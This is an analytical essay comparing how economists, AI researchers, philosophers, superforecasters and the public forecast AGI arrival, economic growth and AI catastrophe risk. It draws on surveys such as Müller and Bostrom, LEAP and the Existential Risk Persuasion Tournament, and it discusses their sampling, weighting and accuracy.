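Explosive growth needs a feedback loop. Karger and colleagues describe a 2023 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, more output pays for more machines, the machines produce more goods and ideas, and the ideas make the machines more productive. Economists have found that ideas are getting harder to find. In a 2020 study that Fisher and Severini cite, research productivity was halving about every 13 years. When only humans do research, the number of researchers can't grow fast enough to offset this decline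 for long. If machines do the research, the research workforce can grow as fast as people can build computers, and ε in the equation above may become positive. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 about even odds if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Acemoglu and the explosive-growth theorists could both be right, he about the next ten years and they about the decades after. If they do disagree, it is over a few assumptions, and no one profession can check them all. AI researchers are best placed to say which tasks machines will be able to do, and they have good reason to question a profitability figure based on computer vision. Economists, and sociologists who study how organisations change, can better judge whether firms will find the machines worth using. Judging whether AI can automate research requires both kinds of knowledge, since a laboratory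 may have to wait months for an experiment however fast its AI system works.

Economists also know about an effect that many technologists overlook. When machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on what machines can't provide. As William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s, the sectors where productivity rises slowly then hold back the whole economy's growth. This limit disappears only if machines can do practically everything.

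### What economists and AI experts forecast

The comparison by Karger and colleagues comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 in industry and 25 in policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Experts earned $100 an hour, and the survey took eight hours on average, so the answers are more considered than those in most polls.

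Everyone gave forecasts for the US economy in 2030 and 2050, then again assuming that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and do them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The researchers told participants that regulation, social norms and other obstacles might still delay adoption.

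| Median forecast, except first row (averages) | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, after rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, after rapid progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
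| Wealth held by the richest 10% in 2050, after rapid progress | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Economists and AI experts expected about the same progress in AI but differed over how much rapid progress would raise growth. The economists' median forecast under rapid progress was 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in 20 years. The AI experts' median was 5.3%, which would double it in a little over 13. Both are far below the 30% a year that some growth theorists discuss. The economists were very unsure, with a typical range of 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress.

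In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technology takes a long time to spread. With electricity, cars and personal computers, decades passed between the invention and a measurable rise in productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the people with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them doubted that GDP would still be a meaningful measure in a world that had changed so much.

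The economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by statistically separating disagreement about capability from disagreement about its economic effects. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run remained when they assumed the same level of AI in 2030. This is fairly strong support for consulting economists, because it implies that AI researchers could settle how capable AI will be without settling what it will do to the economy. But two people who assume the same AI in 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2050, so some of the remaining disagreement may still be about technology.

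The sample also has weaknesses. Of the 4,866 experts the researchers invited, 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. Only two of the economists came from the group of well-known people the researchers had tried to recruit. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results, but the views of the 97% who didn't complete the survey remain unknown.

Asking economists what will happen is also different from asking them what to do. Economists in the survey predicted that a job guarantee would bring more people into the labour force than any of the other five policies, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. People do not need to be good at forecasting to have a claim to be heard on such a choice.

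### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument from slow adoption comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through society. Methods can improve in months, but the spread of products depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, which usually takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came much later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they count electricity as a normal technology.

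*Understanding AI as a social technology*, a social scientist's response to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, accepts that they leave room for sweeping social and political consequences, but suggests that their training as computer scientists limits what they can say about those consequences. It argues that the world is rapidly entering a future that is neither normal nor the singularity as commonly portrayed. Social shocks look trivial to someone who expects machines to replace humanity within a couple of decades, but extremely important to someone who does not. On this view, social scientists should study the shocks that are already happening.

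"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in the same month as "AI as Normal Technology", is a more direct challenge. In it, an AI company uses its systems to speed up its own research, so slow adoption by hospitals or factories would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that such a system would still have to act in a world of slow institutions before it changed much. Historians of electricity can't settle this disagreement, because electric motors did not help to design better motors.

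### Who is most confident in a technology?

Sociologists can also study the experts themselves. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to say that people trust a technology more the better they know it. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how much could be wrong with them. People who relied on the figures without having produced them were the most certain, and people committed to a rival weapon, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were the least certain. If uncertainty is plotted against distance from the work, the line starts fairly high, dips to the trough in the middle and then climbs.

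If AI follows the same pattern, an outsider should be wary of confidence from investors, officials and managers who depend on AI researchers' claims but have never had to produce them. The survey by Karger and colleagues provides a rough check. For growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress, the typical low and high forecasts were 7 percentage points apart among AI experts, 6 among economists and superforecasters, and 4.6 among the public. The public was furthest from the work and the most certain, which partly fits the pattern. But the public may have less practice at giving ranges, and most people have no particular commitment to AI or to a rival.

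The trough describes how sure people are, not who is right. Supporters of bombers had a motive to doubt missiles, but the missiles could still have been less accurate than their defenders claimed. The guidance engineers in MacKenzie's example also had a device that had been built and that they could at least partly test, so no group forecasting AGI is in quite the same position.

### When the past is a poor guide

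The main objection to consulting these fields is that they reason from past technologies, and AGI may differ from all of them in the most important respect. Steam engines, electricity and computers made workers more productive, but people still had to run them and think of improvements. AGI, by definition, could do much of that itself. Every growth statistic comes from an economy in which nobody could manufacture more workers or scientists. Electricity took decades to spread, which may therefore show how slowly people reorganise factories but be little help in predicting how quickly AGI would do it.

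Economic models have failed before because they left out something important. Edge's *Collective Awareness* describes how FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, predicted only slight economic harm before the financial crisis of 2008 and was wrong by a factor of twenty. The model left out the banking system, so it could not represent a wave of bank failures. Economists added banks after the crisis, once they knew what was missing. A growth model that leaves out machines doing research could be wrong for the same reason.

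The objection applies less to some of what these fields know. Some economic reasoning, such as Hanson's reply to Ford about where the income goes, relies on accounting and does not require AGI to resemble electricity. Governments and voters will also respond as ordinary people do, for as long as people remain in charge. Sceptics reply that no one can foresee the behaviour of creatures much smarter than humans. Hanson notes that, if so, social scientists should be worse at predicting smarter people. But clever people share other people's basic needs and motives, and an AI system might not.

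Studying the past can also lead to forecasts of dramatic change. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reported in 2016 that Hanson thinks economic history points to another transition on the scale of farming or industry, with AI a good guess for its source. An economist who starts from the last fifty years expects growth of about 2% a year, but growth has sped up dramatically before in the last ten thousand years. Choosing which period to start from takes historical judgement, and a historian can at least explain what caused the earlier transitions and whether the same causes are present now.

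*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes that social scientists use behavioural experiments to study people's reactions to technologies that do not yet exist. New inventions can change what people consider acceptable, as the contraceptive pill changed attitudes to sex before marriage, and an experiment might detect such a change early. In an experiment on AGI, however, participants would have grown up without it, and experimenters would have to guess how it behaves.

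## Do different groups of experts give different answers?

Technical researchers, philosophers and economists know different things about AGI, so they may well expect different futures. Checking this requires deciding who counts as an expert, and the organisers of the best-known surveys have decided very differently. Müller and Bostrom mostly asked people who study or build AI, and so did Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey, LEAP, that also includes economists and policy specialists. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of AI experts in 2025, and Elon University's *Survey X* (2018) drew on a much wider range of people.

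| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | People at conferences on AGI or the theory of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 |
| Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts), 2023 | People who had published in the past year at one of six leading AI venues | 2,778 |
| Murphy and colleagues (LEAP), 2025 | Computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists whom policymakers would be likely to consult | 339 |
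| Pew, 2025 | People living in the US who had written for or presented at AI-related conferences | 1,013 |
| Elon University, 2018 | Technology developers, executives, policy leaders, researchers and activists | 979 |

The Elon canvassing, which its organisers call non-scientific, included the first head of the body that coordinates internet addresses and the founder of a company that develops neural interfaces. Neither job would qualify anyone for the AI Impacts survey. LEAP's definition of an expert depends on whom officials tend to consult, which is a sensible way to find out what a government is likely to hear but doesn't show whether those people are right. LEAP's organisers plan to check accuracy separately, by scoring each forecast once they know the outcome.

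### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups:

- 88 people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised
- 111 people who had just attended two conferences in Oxford, one on AGI and one on its impacts and risks
- about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers
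- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that HLMI would exist. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (existential catastrophe).

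| Group | Replied | 50% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Extremely good outcome | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 28% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 31% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 20% | 8% |
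| All | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 24% | 18% |

The dates and the figures for superintelligence are medians, and the last two columns are means.

The groups nearly agreed about when HLMI would arrive, with medians no more than ten years apart. People within the same group disagreed far more. The two kinds of disagreement can be compared by splitting the variance, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean:

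total variance = variance between group means + average variance within groups

The means and standard deviations that Müller and Bostrom report give a variance of about 110 between groups and about 24,000 within them. Group membership would therefore explain less than 1% of the variation in dates. The exact share means little, because a few people chose very distant years (the form allowed any year up to 5000), which inflates the variance within groups.

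The highest group mean for existential catastrophe was four times the lowest. The AGI group was gloomier than the most-cited authors, but it also gave extreme outcomes more weight overall, putting 52% of its probability on the best and worst outcomes combined, compared with their 28%. It was much more confident that superintelligence would soon follow HLMI. Part of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about how powerful AI will become.

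If only superintelligence arriving within those 30 years could cause an existential catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe given its arrival would be 24/90, or about 27%, for the AGI group and 8/50, or 16%, for the most-cited authors. The AGI group's figure is three times as high before this adjustment and less than twice as high after it. These numbers are rough because the calculation divides a mean by a median.

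### Why this is not philosophers against engineers

Of the four groups, people at the AGI conferences gave the highest probability of catastrophe, and Müller and Bostrom say that the vast majority of them did technical work. So although the paper labels the two conference groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical", the results don't show that philosophers worry about AI and engineers don't.

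Only 20 of the 170 respondents named philosophy as their main discipline, while 107 named computer science. Even if all 20 philosophers were in the philosophy and theory group, they made up less than half of its respondents. Based on the list of speakers, AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes the conference as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others. Müller and Bostrom do not break down the catastrophe figures by discipline, so their survey gives no separate estimate for philosophers.

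The groups differed in other ways that could matter more than training. People who go to a conference on AGI probably already take the idea seriously. The AGI group also received the questionnaire about ten days after a meeting on AI's risks. Both conference groups knew the pollsters, but most of the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors probably did not. The most-cited authors were also older than most academics.

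### The people who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who compared AI with alchemy in 1965, had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference but refused to answer the questionnaire. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If others felt the same way and stayed silent, the results would overstate how much experts expected HLMI.

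To check whether non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy and theory conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to answer. Three replied. Two were from the most-cited group and expected HLMI earlier than that group's mean and median. The third was from the conference group and gave an estimate between its mean and median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though they accept that the sample is very small.

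The check has two other weaknesses. People who answer only after a personal email may differ from those who, like Dreyfus, reject the questionnaire itself. Müller and Bostrom also compared only the dates, on which the groups already roughly agreed, and not the chance of catastrophe.

The people who didn't respond could easily have changed the catastrophe figures. Müller and Bostrom told the 100 most-cited authors in their invitation that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, but 71 did not. If those 71 had given an average of 2%, the figure for the whole group would be about 4% instead of 8%, and if they had given 20%, it would be more than 16%.

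### One survey, four averages

The overall chance of catastrophe also depends on how much each group counts. If every respondent counts equally, the average is

(43 × 18% + 72 × 24% + 26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) / 170 ≈ 17%

Other choices are just as easy to defend:

| How the groups count | Group with the most influence | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| By number of respondents | AGI conferences (42%) | 17% |
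| One vote per group | None (25% each) | 14% |
| By number of people invited | Greek AI association (46%) | 12% |
| Only the two "technical" groups, by respondents | Most-cited authors (53%) | 7% |

Müller and Bostrom report 18%, one percentage point higher than the average of their group figures when every respondent counts equally. The project's website, PT-AI, lists 19%, but the five outcomes there add up to 110%. Neither source explains the discrepancy, so a difference of a point or two in these figures isn't worth arguing about.

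The difference between 17% and 7% is substantial, and it comes entirely from how the groups are weighted. Counting respondents equally gives more influence to groups with higher response rates. The AGI conferences supplied a fifth of the people invited but more than two fifths of the answers. Weighting by invitations corrects for this, but then 26 Greek researchers represent all 250 who were invited. Giving the four groups equal weight assumes that they are equally expert, and leaving out the conference groups assumes that they aren't expert at all. The choice between these methods depends on who counts as an expert, so it can't be settled by a statistical rule.

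### LEAP and its members

LEAP was designed to compare professions directly. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Experts receive about $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

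Even here the groups are not clearly separate. The organisers classify people mainly by where they work now, so a much-cited computer scientist who has moved to an AI company counts as industry. They also let participants recommend others.

People with ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, were 14% of those invited to take part but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories were 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. When the organisers gave more weight to underrepresented people and less to overrepresented ones, the overall results hardly changed.

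This is reassuring about the averages, but it doesn't show that people with and without those ties agree. If forecasts from people with ties were 10 percentage points higher on average, reducing their share from 28% to 12%, as the weighting did, would lower the overall average by only 1.6 points. Weighting also can't correct for any difference between the laboratory staff who answered and their colleagues who didn't.

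### Differences between professions and between individuals

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four professions in the first three surveys, and the differences they did find were small and rarely statistically significant. But each profession had so few people that the surveys could have missed a moderate difference. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours in 2030. A rough calculation from the reported spread suggests that economists and computer scientists would have to differ by about 5 percentage points on this question for the gap to be statistically significant.

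Individual experts differed from one another by much more than the typical expert differed from the typical member of the public. A quarter of the experts expected AI to assist in 9% of working hours or less, and another quarter expected 30% or more, so the middle half covered a range of 21 points. The median expert said 18%, and the median member of the public said 10%. Experts also disagreed in their written explanations. One believed there was wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI, and another called the survey's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

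The median forecast doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. Across all the questions that let forecasters give a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast accounted for the other 49%.

Experts and the public did differ consistently. The public expected significantly slower progress than experts in 71% of the comparisons and faster progress in 21%. Murphy and colleagues measured the size of the difference with a statistic called Cliff's delta. For one randomly chosen expert and one randomly chosen member of the public, it is

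δ = P(expert expects faster progress) − P(member of the public expects faster progress)

The result was 0.16. Ignoring ties, if one expert were paired with one member of the public, the expert would expect faster progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%. The difference is real, but someone who guessed that the person expecting faster progress was the expert would be wrong about two times in five.

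### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

The posts on LEAP's eighth and ninth surveys (April to June 2026) combine the four professions into one group and compare it with superforecasters and the public. The first two rows below show median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The other two show the percentage of each group who held a given view.

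| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Expect AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

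Superforecasters gave the highest chance of a major harmful event but were also the most hopeful overall, while the public gave the lowest chance and was the least hopeful. The groups therefore can't be ranked from optimistic to pessimistic. On relationships, the experts sided with the public.

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about AGI. LEAP defines it as a commercially available system that can outperform the top tenth of professionals at most of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

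The 2050 date applies only "if that happens", so the overall chance by 2050 is lower than 50%. An 80% chance that it happens at all, multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, is 40%. Based on the experts' other answers, the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. Any comparison of LEAP's 2050 with Müller and Bostrom's dates should allow for this and for LEAP's much more demanding definition.

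In the ninth survey, experts' answers about catastrophe also depended on how fast AI was assumed to progress. They estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This fivefold difference within one panel is larger than the gap between Müller and Bostrom's highest and lowest groups.

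### The scenario question

In LEAP's most quoted early result, experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, 28% to "slow" progress, and about half to a moderate scenario in between. AI is a useful assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

Critics objected that the question was about which of the three scenarios the panel would choose in 2030 as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. There was no option for anything slower than "slow", so a world in which AI fell well short of the slow scenario would still count as slow. The 28% therefore cannot be read as the chance that the slow scenario comes true.

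The question also did not distinguish between a share of the panel and a probability. One expert might be certain that a quarter of the panel will call the progress rapid, while another might think there is a one-in-four chance that the whole panel will. Both would answer 25%, so readers can't tell from the average answer which of these the experts meant.

Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its report and post after the criticism, and pointed to the blogger titotal's full explanation of the error. Nobody knows how different the answers to a better question would have been. The later question about AGI also depends on what the panel will think in future, but it is plainly worded as a request for the probability that a majority will agree.

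### Where group membership matters

Profession seems to affect experts' answers most when a question falls within one profession's subject. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, for example, economists expected less growth from AI than AI experts did. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, AI specialists gave far higher probabilities of extinction than superforecasters did.

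The gap is wider between members of the AI safety community and everyone else. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI calls such views fairly common in the AI safety community. The median LEAP expert gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. LEAP's stricter definition explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

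Müller and Bostrom's results fit the same pattern. The people who chose to attend the AGI conferences gave the earliest date and the highest chance of catastrophe, although most of them did technical work. A young engineer who goes to meetings about AI risk may well agree more with a philosopher she meets there than with a senior engineer who stays away. LEAP's organisers record both profession and ties to effective altruism, so they could test this by comparing people with and without those ties within each profession, though some groups would be very small.

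## Which groups have predicted AI better so far?

A group can disagree with everyone else and still be right, so it helps to check how accurate each group's past predictions were. Nobody can score most forecasts about AGI yet, but people have been predicting progress in AI for decades, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed. Those predictions can also be used to test forecasting skill, a qualification that requires a record of accurate predictions but no training in AI, philosophy or economics.

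### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for forecasts in the 1980s. Over about twenty years, 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living gave him tens of thousands of probabilities for events such as the fall of a government. In his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the average expert did about as well as random guessing and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. Specialists were hardly better inside their own field than outside it. Accuracy also fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, and was close to chance at about five years.

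Experts who drew on many sources and readily changed their minds were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory. This suggested that some people are good forecasters, but that CVs are a poor way to identify them.

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project picked the most accurate 2% each year, called them superforecasters, and let them work in teams the following year. Superforecasters' combined forecasts had an error score a quarter lower than regular forecasters' combined forecasts, according to figures in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024).

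Superforecasters are performance experts in Muehlhauser's sense, but their record comes from questions such as whether a certain country would enter a recession within a year. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on forecasting by AI systems, notes that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others.

### Sixty years of predictions about AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the first systematic study of AI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection commissioned by the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which contained 257 predictions going back to Alan Turing's in 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author had given a range, and counted how many years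 after the prediction it fell.

More than a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Experts and non-experts gave much the same spread of dates, and recent predictions looked like older ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the predictions showed little sign of expertise. If AI researchers knew something useful about the date, their predictions should have differed from everyone else's, or at least agreed more closely with each other.

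AI Impacts later reviewed the same data and reported errors in the analysis that cast doubt on the similarity between expert and non-expert predictions. Its staff also separated people who worked on AGI from other AI researchers. The AGI researchers and the futurists expected human-level AI considerably sooner than other AI researchers did, and people outside all these groups expected it even later. AI Impacts agreed, however, that people making predictions before and after 2000 expected human-level AI to be a similar number of years away.

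The collection of predictions can't show which group was more accurate, whichever analysis is right. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every predicted date that had passed was wrong, and predictions of later dates could not yet have failed. People who think AI is coming soon also have more reason to say so in public.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A fairer comparison gives different groups the same questions at the same time. Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute did this from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

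The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and specialists with other specialists, and they revised them.
3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at what the other teams had forecast and could make final changes.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its incentives in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. Teammates also voted on whose explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

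Because a prize for being right about 2100 would not motivate participants, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for distant dates. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the specialists would say. The closer those predictions were, the better they scored. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people asked to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-run questions as people paid directly for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. Nobody knows whether the method works for questions about the end of the century.

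Rose Hadshar and the institute give the final medians for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| Risk from AI | AI specialists (about 30) | Superforecasters (88) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
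| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger thinks they agreed on natural causes because people can estimate how often asteroids strike from the historical record, whereas there is no such record of extinctions from AI or nuclear war. The agreement also counts against the idea that specialists exaggerate all small risks.

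Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The AI specialists then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the AI specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. Between the first stage and the end, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% among the specialists and from 0.5% to 0.38% among the superforecasters, narrowing the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But more specialists than superforecasters dropped out along the way, and Karger says that news during those months may have reassured some of those who stayed.

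They say this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing faint clues about the future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they think, and do so more freely when no result will ever embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence covers only the worried participants, but the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts either, and they were just as unlikely to be embarrassed by how their forecasts for 2100 turn out.

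The debate may also have been too shallow to persuade anyone. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote an account that Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten. McCluskey noticed nobody "with substantial expertise in machine learning" among the people he dealt with, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. He thought the participants should have concentrated on a few questions, such as how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability, instead of spreading their arguments over 59. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

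Karger read the discussions as they happened and found that their quality varied a lot. In some, a specialist cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were only one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion stalled. But Karger doubts that more time would have produced agreement. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people, half chosen roughly for being worried about AI and half for being sceptical. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. The two groups barely converged, even though each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject.

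### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025, counting each date separately. Superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

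Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Four of the questions were about how AI systems would perform on tests. Three of them covered MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

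The Brier score shows how costly these misses were. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome,

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The specialists gave a probability of 21.4% to the result on MATH, and the superforecasters gave 9.3%, so their scores are

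specialists: (0.214 − 1)² ≈ 0.62

superforecasters: (0.093 − 1)² ≈ 0.82

The table applies the same formula to all four questions, treating each group's average as if it were one person's forecast.

| Outcome | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
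| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The specialists did better on all four questions, but both groups scored worse on each than someone who had answered 50%. That comparison is a little harsh, because the organisers asked about a range of possible results and then looked up the probability given to the one that occurred. Even a good forecaster will sometimes give 20% to what happens. Four misses in the same direction are harder to excuse, although they aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models was behind all of them.

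The specialists' lead on AI may also reflect a tendency among specialists in the tournament to expect faster technological change in general. This tendency made their forecasts about climate technology worse. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. AI specialists may have understood AI better than the superforecasters did, or specialists may simply be hopeful about the technologies they study and have been lucky that AI advanced quickly. Four related questions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

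Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Even the median did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

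### Other tests, up to 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. There too, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the true results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". In the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the specialists' was about $65 million. By 2023, when Alexander wrote about the tournament, a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

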